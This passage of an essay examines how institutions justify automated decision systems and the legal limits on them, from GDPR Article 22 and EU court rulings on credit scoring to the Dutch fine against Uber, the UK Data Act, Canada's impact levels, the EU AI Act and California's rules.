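Even with a perfect prediction of who will miss a hearing, a court would still have to decide whether to jail those people or send them a reminder. It may jail them, although many might come if someone reminded them. Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah reported in 2020 that text messages reduced missed hearings for minor offences in New York by about a fifth.

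Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that such a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it. Coston and Kawakami (2022) make a milder proposal in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. They take ideas from the theory of testing, which asks whether a test measures what it is supposed to, and turn them into questions for an agency to discuss before deciding whether to build a system.

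The argument works better as a presumption against these systems than as proof that they all fail. Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems because the stakes were high, so those eight may not represent the rest. Human decisions have several of the same flaws, since a judge may also have a vague aim and treat groups differently. Some organisations have already met part of the burden of justifying their systems. The company tested what happened when it acted on an algorithm's predictions by interviewing software engineers whom its own staff would have rejected. An agency whose system fails the tests could use a simple published rule or a lottery, or offer help to everyone, instead of returning to human judgement.

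### When customers can't leave

Private firms usually need less justification than public institutions for how they decide. A café owner may choose her suppliers with software or by tossing a coin, and she doesn't owe the rejected suppliers a hearing. Her customers can go elsewhere if they dislike the result. A lender whose model refuses good borrowers loses them to its competitors, so it has a reason to improve the model. By contrast, someone who is refused a government benefit cannot apply to another government for it.

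This defence of private firms holds only to the extent that people have alternatives. A borrower can change her bank, but she never chose the credit bureau and can't take her file away from it, because the bureau's customers are lenders. Sergio Ramirez couldn't have avoided TransUnion's false terrorist alert by shopping around. A driver who gets most of her income through Uber can't easily leave either. Ching-Fu Lin, in *Sorting Teachers Out* (2023), cites a report that eight of the ten largest American companies track individual workers' productivity, often in real time. Some staff are paid only for the minutes when software detects them working. An employee who objects can resign, but she gains little if other employers in her trade use similar software.

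Online platforms also make rules for millions of people who never voted for them. Unlike Danaher, Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" to mean that people believe those in power have a right to that power. Social media made it far easier to speak in public, yet many users still ask why a few companies should set the rules. Meta created an Oversight Board to hear appeals about posts and publish the reasons for its decisions. Abiri thinks such procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but that they can't justify giving the company so much power over public speech.

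Engin and colleagues see this as a lasting difference between states and platforms. A government that lacks technical skill can acquire it, at least in principle, but a company can't gain a democratic mandate by improving its product, because its managers still answer to shareholders. The comparison favours real governments less than ideal ones. An election is a crude way to correct an algorithm, and a dissatisfied user can leave a platform sooner than she can replace a government. A state that ran the main platforms would also have dangerous control over its critics.

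A middle course is to leave powerful firms in private hands but give them public duties. One precedent is *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), in which the US Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices of Chicago's grain warehouses because a few firms controlled a service the public depended on. By similar reasoning, a credit bureau or dominant platform that controls access to a livelihood could have a duty to give people reasons for its decisions and a fair appeal, while a café owner could still decide arbitrarily.

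### Small delegations that are hard to reverse

Engin and colleagues warn that decisions made now can lock in technical systems that future citizens never chose and can't easily reverse. Institutions rarely hand over all their decisions at once, so this lock-in could also happen through small steps that each seem reasonable. Engin and colleagues add that unfairness can build up unnoticed, because a pattern may be visible only across millions of decisions, none of which seems important enough to need a person.

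Suppose an office with 100 caseworkers automates a fifth of its remaining work each year and reduces its staff to match. It has 80 caseworkers after one year and about 33 after five. Undoing any one of these steps would require hiring at most 20 people, but undoing all five would require hiring 67, with only a third of the experienced staff left to train them.

Some evidence suggests that skill and control do disappear. Police officers, prosecutors and judges all once made legal judgements in Dutch speeding cases, but the staff of the new collection agency mostly entered data, checked addresses and handled payments. The small study of bowel doctors suggests that professionals may lose skill as well. In Houston, only the supplier could calculate the teachers' scores. Britain's Post Office still relied on Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software in 2025, more than five years after a High Court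 judge found serious faults in it. Prosecutors had used Horizon's records to convict hundreds of innocent branch managers.

Institutions have also reversed course quickly. Australia stopped averaging incomes, Amsterdam ended its pilot, and Houston stopped using its scores to dismiss teachers. The fastest reversal came in England in August 2020, after the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, set A-level grades, which universities use to choose students, with an algorithm that lowered almost 40% of the grades teachers had proposed. The government abandoned the results after four days of protests.

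It could do so because every teacher had already submitted a grade for every student. Amsterdam similarly still had caseworkers who could investigate applications. These well-known cases can't show how often institutions manage to go back, since cases where an agency can no longer replace its system attract less attention. But they suggest that reversal is much easier while people are still doing the work.

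An agency can keep that option open with a modest amount of staff time. If the benefits office receives its 10,000 claims in a month and caseworkers decide a random 5% without the software, they will handle 500 claims. At half an hour each, that is 250 hours of work, or roughly two full-time staff. The office could also use their decisions to check whether the software still does better than people. It would need a contract that lets it take its data and the model to another supplier, and it has the most power to insist on those terms before it signs.

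## Legal limits on automated decisions

An agency that has some caseworkers decide without software usually does so by choice, but the law requires a person for some decisions. Legislators have set different tests for when this applies. The European Union's oldest rule depends on whether a human took part, Canada's on how much harm the decision could do, and the EU's newer AI Act on what the system is for.

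### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. A French law of 1978 had already barred courts from judging a person's behaviour by an automated profile alone, and the EU adopted a similar rule for all its members in 1995.

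Refusing someone a loan or stopping her benefit is serious enough for Article 22 to apply, while choosing which shoe advert she sees normally isn't. Even for serious decisions, an institution can do without a human in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
- The person has explicitly consented.

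An institution that relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision must let the person affected give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. If it relies on a law, that law must contain the safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

The exception for laws lets governments authorize many of their own automated decisions. Dutch law, for example, lets public bodies automate decisions that their public tasks require, as long as they don't use personal data to evaluate or predict something about the person. Companies can't pass laws, so they normally have to rely on a contract or consent.

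Article 22 also fits awkwardly with systems that only choose whom to check. Advice published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch senate, discusses software that picks out some tax returns for an official to decide and issues the assessments on the rest. Those assessments are solely automated decisions with legal effect, so the article applies most clearly to the taxpayers whom the software didn't pick. According to the advice, selection can itself have a significant effect if the tax office automatically stores the result or shares it for other uses. But a model that only chose claims for a benefit review could fall outside the rule, even if claimants lost money for missing the deadline to send in evidence.

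### When the supplier of a score is the decider

Two companies can divide a decision so that neither seems responsible for it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete data she thought was wrong. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but treated the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision.

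The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender counted as the decider, the woman could demand an explanation from the lender, which didn't know how the score worked, but not from the company that produced it. The court also said that Article 22 is a prohibition, so institutions have to obey it even if nobody complains.

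The judgment makes it harder for an institution to avoid responsibility by buying its decisions from someone else, but the court didn't define "strongly". Suppose one lender refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and another refuses 60 because its staff also look at savings and job history. SCHUFA probably counts as making the decisions for the first lender's applicants but not for the second's, although it sent both lenders the same kind of score. It can't tell from its own files which decisions count as its own. It could ask lenders to promise that they consider other facts, but it would be hard to check whether they do.

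The ruling also covers scores better than the data behind them. A phone company that wrongly reports a late payment can cause a borrower to be refused a loan, but it has predicted nothing about her, so it probably hasn't made a decision under Article 22. She would have to use her separate right to have wrong data corrected.

American law has moved in a similar direction by different means. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that a supplier of screening software had acted as the employers' agent.

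### What a company has to explain

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that people subject to such decisions can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. The court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and easy to understand. The bureau might meet its duty by telling her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

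Such an explanation would let her check whether the bureau's data were correct, but it wouldn't have to justify counting those data against her, so it would be less useful for challenging a bad rule.

The court also limited trade secrecy. A company that claims a secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. The court held that EU law does not allow an Austrian law under which secrecy normally took priority. In November 2025 a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

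### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The new text would replace people's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which institutions may make them. It would also specify that an institution may decide by software alone even if a human could have made the decision.

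There is a reasonable case for that last change. A human could make almost any decision, given enough time, so on a strict reading automation is almost never "necessary" for a contract and the exception rarely applies. But if it doesn't matter whether a human could make the decision, a company could more easily call automation necessary just because staff are expensive. The campaign group EDRi objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal would give up a prohibition with limited exceptions.

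The change has not become law. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text omitted it, and that the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, was discussing a second compromise in April 2026. In November, the law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) still described Article 22 with its three original exceptions.

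### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty under Article 22 so far. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, the case began with a complaint CNIL received in 2020 from a human rights association on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

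The case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip without intending to complete it. It also suspended drivers for low customer ratings and, the authority found, permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers couldn't earn through Uber while their accounts were closed. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board of European data protection authorities, adds that Uber had told drivers too little about these automated decisions and has since stopped the violations.

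Uber replied that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. These reviews happen only on request, so a driver suspended on Friday and reinstated on Tuesday still loses a weekend's fares. Under Article 22, human review is one of the safeguards a company must provide when an exception applies, and it doesn't turn the original decision into a human one. CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*, consider this absence the decisive point. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal analysis website, adds that a review must be effective and able to change the outcome, and that the authority found Uber's reviews did not meet this standard.

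Courts can disagree about whether a review meets that standard. In a separate case about drivers dismissed for alleged fraud, an Amsterdam court accepted in 2021 that Uber's staff in Kraków had properly reviewed the decisions. In 2023 the appeal court concluded that the staff's role had been little more than symbolic.

In the rest of its defence, reported in Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. It also says that few people were affected, since it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes fraud suspensions and other years, so it doesn't measure how many drivers the practices harmed. It is more relevant to the size of the fine, which is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion,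 compared with a legal maximum of 4%, or €1.78 billion.

Uber has appealed, and there was no final ruling when the board published its summary in October 2026. Records of who approved each deactivation could settle the dispute about permanent removal. For the brief suspensions, the harder legal question is how long someone has to go without income before the effect is significant. The fine could also be reduced or annulled. An analysis cited by PPC Land found that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or were under challenge. None of the money goes to the drivers. Six years after the complaint, a Swiss group that helped them is preparing a class action for compensation.

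The EU's newer Platform Work Directive, mentioned in IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. This avoids the argument about what counts as significant. Member states are still writing the directive into their own laws.

### Permission with safeguards in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. British organisations can now automate most significant decisions on the basis of "legitimate interests", meaning a reasonable purpose of their own that the person's interests don't outweigh. They no longer need a contract, a law or consent, but the limits on sensitive data are still strict. They have to tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide a human review on request. Mills & Reeve warn that Uber's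 process would not necessarily have been legal in the UK either.

The British approach avoids paying people to approve decisions that almost nobody would dispute, but it relies on people to complain when they receive a bad decision. PPC Land cites a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. If claimants at the benefits office were equally unaware, more than 300 of the 960 people whose payments were wrongly stopped wouldn't know they could ask for a review.

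The Act also lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as "meaningful human involvement". The government is one of the country's largest users of automated decisions, so it can help define the standard that applies to its own departments. Parliament can reject such regulations but very rarely does.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies to federal departments. It covers systems that use fixed rules or machine learning, whether they assist officials or replace them. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels.

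| Level | Expected effect on people | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | High and difficult to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | A person |

Focusing human review on the decisions where mistakes do the most damage lets a department treat approvals and refusals differently. Canada's immigration department, for example, has used models that can find routine visitor visa applicants eligible but can't refuse anyone.

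The questionnaire's weak point is that the department fills it in itself. The answers produce an impact score, and the boundary between levels II and III is 50% of the maximum. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions, such as consultation and testing, gets 15% taken off its impact score. A benefits system that scored 55% would be at level III, but with enough precautions its score would fall to about 47%, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision.

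Some of those precautions do reduce the risk, so the discount has some justification. But an official who is keen to automate could also lower the score by describing a stopped payment as reversible because the department can pay the money back later, even though the claimant may be evicted in the meantime. Departments have to publish their assessments, which lets outsiders challenge the answers, but this check works only if someone reads them. The directive does not bind private companies.

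### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including choosing whom to hire or dismiss, assessing people's credit, deciding who gets essential public benefits, and helping judges apply the law. Suppliers of these systems must use training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also design the systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary skill, training and authority.

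Under the Act, reviewers should be aware of automation bias. But awareness alone is unlikely to stop them from making good systems worse, especially if they defer for fear of blame.

The duties on data quality are new and potentially more useful, because they apply before anyone has made a decision. They might have forced Amsterdam to check whether past investigations represented ordinary welfare applicants. They offer less protection against errors in the record of the person being judged. An organisation must ensure that this record is relevant only to the extent that it controls the data, so a benefits agency that relies on another body's outdated database, as South Africa's does, could argue that it isn't responsible for the errors.

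Another gap in the Act is its definition of AI, which generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would therefore probably fall outside the Act, although it did more harm than many systems that learn from data. A supplier can also conclude that its system isn't high-risk because it only does preparatory work, unless the system profiles people.

Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for the listed uses until 2 December 2027. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports the agreement on a new timeline. The agreement also set fixed dates for people's right to be told that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. For now, Europeans rejected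 by such a system depend mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

### California's ban on dismissal by AI

In 2026 California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on automated decisions at work in October 2025, calling its restrictions too broad. The ban is easier to understand than Article 22 because losing a job is clearly significant. But it doesn't protect applicants whom software screens out, and the word "alone" raises the same problem as "solely" does in Europe. If a manager signs a software-generated list of 40 names, the employer can say that a person made the decision.

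California's privacy regulator has set a stricter test in separate rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The manager with 40 names would probably fail this test, but a regulator would need evidence of what she did that afternoon to prove it.

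### The behaviour each rule rewards

The table shows how three of these laws would probably treat a benefits office under their control.

| What the office does | GDPR, Article 22 | Canada's directive | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model stops payments, and staff look only at complaints | Banned unless an exception applies | Allowed at levels I and II | Allowed if trained staff can oversee and stop the system |
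| A caseworker approves each stop after two minutes | Allowed if a court accepts the review as meaningful | Allowed at every level | Allowed if she has enough skill and authority |
| A fixed formula stops payments | The same as for a model | The same as for a model | Probably not covered |

The office can avoid Article 22's ban with the least staff time by adding a reviewer who does only as much as a court will accept. Reviewing the 1,240 flagged claims takes about 41 hours at two minutes each, or 620 hours at half an hour each. The reviewer might barely change the decisions, but if the review counts as meaningful, the claimant loses the article's right to contest the decision and probably the explanation that the Austrian woman won. The AI Act will partly fix this by entitling people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role even when a person makes the final decision.

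In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch authority tried to raise the standard by saying that reviewers must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when necessary. This helps, but it is hard to enforce from outside, because a reviewer who always agrees with the system may be negligent or may be approving correct decisions.

Canada's directive scales its requirements to a decision's impact, so a department has no reason to add a pointless reviewer to a minor decision. The department may be tempted to understate the harm, but an auditor can detect that more easily than whether a caseworker really thought about a file, because the impact assessment is public and claimants can describe what losing a payment did to them. Scaling the rule to impact is therefore the better starting point, provided that someone other than the department can correct the score. At levels III and IV,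 the directive still relies on a person to make the final decision, and it can't ensure that she spends more than two minutes on it.
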